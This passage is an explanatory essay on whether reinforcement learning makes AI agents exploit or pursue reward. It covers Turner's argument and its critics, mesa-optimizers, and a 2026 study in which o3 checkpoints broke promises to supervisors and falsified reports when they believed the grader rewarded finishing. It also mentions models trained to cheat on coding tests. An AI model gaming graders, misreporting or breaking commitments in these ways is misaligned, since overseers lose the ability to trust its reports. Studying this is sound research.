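Whether a model tries an exploit depends partly on how capable the model is. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 attempts during training. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding an exploit, the agent will almost certainly never find it, so training can't reinforce it. If a more skilful agent has a one-in-10,000 chance, it will find the exploit about ten times even without reinforcement, and each success makes another more likely. The agent that copied software in OpenAI's training run is a real example. Good generalisation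 can then spread the problem, because a network that learns to add numbers it hasn't seen may also learn to use an exploit on new tests.

### Overfitting and wrong scores

Overfitting looks much like Goodhart's law. Developers want a model to do well on new data, but they have to train it on existing data. They often also replace the measure they care about. For example, they want an image classifier to be accurate, but gradient descent can't optimise accuracy directly because it changes in jumps, so they minimise a smooth penalty instead. At first, results on the training data and on new data improve together. Later, the training results keep improving while the results on new data level off and sometimes become much worse.

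The standard defences against overfitting have counterparts for stated objectives. Regularisation penalises unusual models, just as a KL penalty penalises unusual outputs. Adding random noise to the inputs makes accidental details harder to exploit. In early stopping, developers end training when results begin to worsen on a *validation set*, a group of examples that training doesn't use. A developer of coding agents could likewise hide some tests and stop training when the agent starts passing more visible tests but fewer hidden ones. This works only while the hidden tests stay out of training and contain different mistakes from the visible ones.

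Another remedy is to make the model much smaller or much larger. Given ten data points, a model with four adjustable parameters can only fit a smooth curve that passes near them. A model with ten parameters can fit every point, but its curve may have to swing wildly between them. A model with 10,000 parameters can fit all ten points with a smooth curve. More capacity helps here because the same curve can fit both the training data and new data.

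That remedy doesn't fix a wrong score. No boat can get the highest possible score in CoastRunners and also finish the race quickly, and a larger network wouldn't change that. In simulations by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, larger networks often did worse on the true reward. More data doesn't help either if it comes from the same faulty source. Overfitting shrinks with more examples, but however many races the agent ran, it would still have earned more points in the lagoon than by racing.

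### Whether a trained agent pursues reward

An agent can exploit a score without having any concept of one, as the boat agent probably did. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner asks whether reinforcement learning would also produce agents that want reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He limits his argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

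Turner describes reward as something that changes an agent, which the agent may not see or want. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot later learns that the button causes these updates. It could press the button itself, but it has no obvious motive, because training has strengthened its interest in rubbish rather than in the button. It may even have a reason to avoid pressing it, since the resulting update could make it care less about rubbish.

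Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that goes along with high reward. If the goal is always the only red object in view, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't try to maximise their number of descendants. Theorems showing that an agent converges on the best possible policy usually require it to explore every option, which no real-world agent can safely do.

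Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that limited exploration would keep an agent from learning to choose actions for their expected reward only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Otherwise, an agent that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour doing so over time. Lukas Finnveden added that with human feedback, an AI could almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highly.

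Steve Byrnes defended part of Turner's case. He argued that early in training, both "complete the task" and "get reward" fit the agent's experience, so the agent may learn to pursue either or both. If it learns to pursue task completion and understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change this goal. Byrnes also noted that training doesn't always produce the policy with slightly higher reward, because regularisation can favour a different one.

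The learning algorithm matters too. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* notes the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A chess program that looks ahead and plays the move with the highest predicted result chooses moves for their expected score.

Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument, and he wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse them. The robot has no thoughts about reward when its training begins, so training has none to strengthen. A language model has already learned a lot about tests, graders and reward from text. If it reasons about what a grader will reward and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning through the process Turner describes.

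### Search inside a trained model

Even if gradient descent is unlike choosing from a list, the model it produces may itself choose from a list of options. A reasoning model can draft several solutions, test them and submit the most promising. Manheim calls a trained system that searches in this way a *mesa-optimizer* and treats it as a critical case. Whatever the system uses to judge its plans then serves as the objective, and its search can go wrong in the same ways as any other.

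Belrose and Pope accept that such systems are possible but doubt that they would scheme. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a very large N, they expect the system to pick something like a plan to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, because that best matches what the classifier has learned about safe plans. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator.

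This is a good objection to assuming that a strong inner search must lead to elaborate plots. But in Belrose and Pope's example, strong search still exploits an imperfect score, and the patient doesn't get the operation. Their disagreement with people who worry about scheming is therefore mainly about what the exploits would look like. Whether they could include manipulation depends on the scorer and on the plans the system can generate. A classifier that has learned superficial features of past plans gives a clever plot a low score, whereas a scorer that predicts real consequences well might give it a high one.

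### Teaching copies of a model opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) tested whether models become *reward-seeking* during training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards is also unreliable, since a capable model may suspect it is being tested.

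The researchers changed the model's beliefs through further training. They trained one copy on fictional documents, written like news articles or academic papers, in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. The result is the difference between the copies:

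grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The opposing preference is essential because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and follow it to please them.

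The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers four checkpoints saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to compare its responsiveness to the preferences of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law on three points of coding style. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed relatively little, so the growth was not just a general increase in responsiveness to everyone's preferences. It was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

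The researchers then switched from coding style to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the job. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
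|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A similar pattern appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The exploits these models had learned weren't in the documents, so learning to cheat on tests seems to have made them more sensitive to graders in general. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards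 the grader on three of four evaluations.

#### What the experiment leaves open

The result is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. That counts against a broad reading of Turner's claim, in which reward stays a minor motive. It doesn't settle his narrower claim about agents that want reward for its own sake, because the method can't distinguish such an agent from one that pleases the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. When the late checkpoint believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task. This resembles the choice of reward over task completion that Turner describes, but an honest agent would also have kept its promise, and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in both conditions.

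The growth over training was observed in a single run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. The additional training may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't measure. A LessWrong commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* objected that it is odd for a company's leadership to have a strict policy on quotation marks, and expected safety training to have made the leadership's wishes count for more. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* offers some indirect support for this expectation. The commenter noticed that the released o3 scored lower there than two checkpoints from the run, and thought safety training was probably the reason.

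Reasoning about graders doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside a scenario's story, and a model can reason this way and then ignore what the grader rewards.

Other evidence is more favourable to Belrose and Pope. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover, and the improvements lasted when testers tried to undo them. This suggests that good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can generalise. But a reward-seeking model might also do well on such benchmarks if it recognised what they rewarded, so the two results don't contradict each other.

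### What would change each side's mind

Turner can accept that training reinforces exploits that occur during training, and so can Belrose and Pope. They disagree with their critics about how networks generalise beyond their training and what a trained agent aims for. For each position, the table gives an observation that would count against it.

| Position | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training usually generalises as people intend (Belrose and Pope) | Networks keep learning unintended goals even after developers vary the training examples |
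| Simple unintended goals will usually win (some of their critics) | A small share of varied examples reliably corrects the goals of very capable models, as it did with the coin |
| Reward won't be a trained agent's main aim (Turner) | After ordinary reinforcement learning, agents reliably give up many kinds of task in exchange for reward |
| Imperfect rewards favour agents that aim for reward (Christiano) | Capable agents with long training on imperfect rewards still do what developers intend when they believe the grader rewards something else |

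Researchers could test the last two positions by repeating the July experiment on several training runs, before and after safety training. If the gap kept growing with more reinforcement learning, and safety training did not reduce it, Christiano's prediction would look much stronger. If safety training closed the gap even on unfamiliar tasks, Turner's view would be easier to defend, unless the models had learned to recognise the implanted beliefs as a test. Højmark and colleagues consider such recognition a real possibility for future models.
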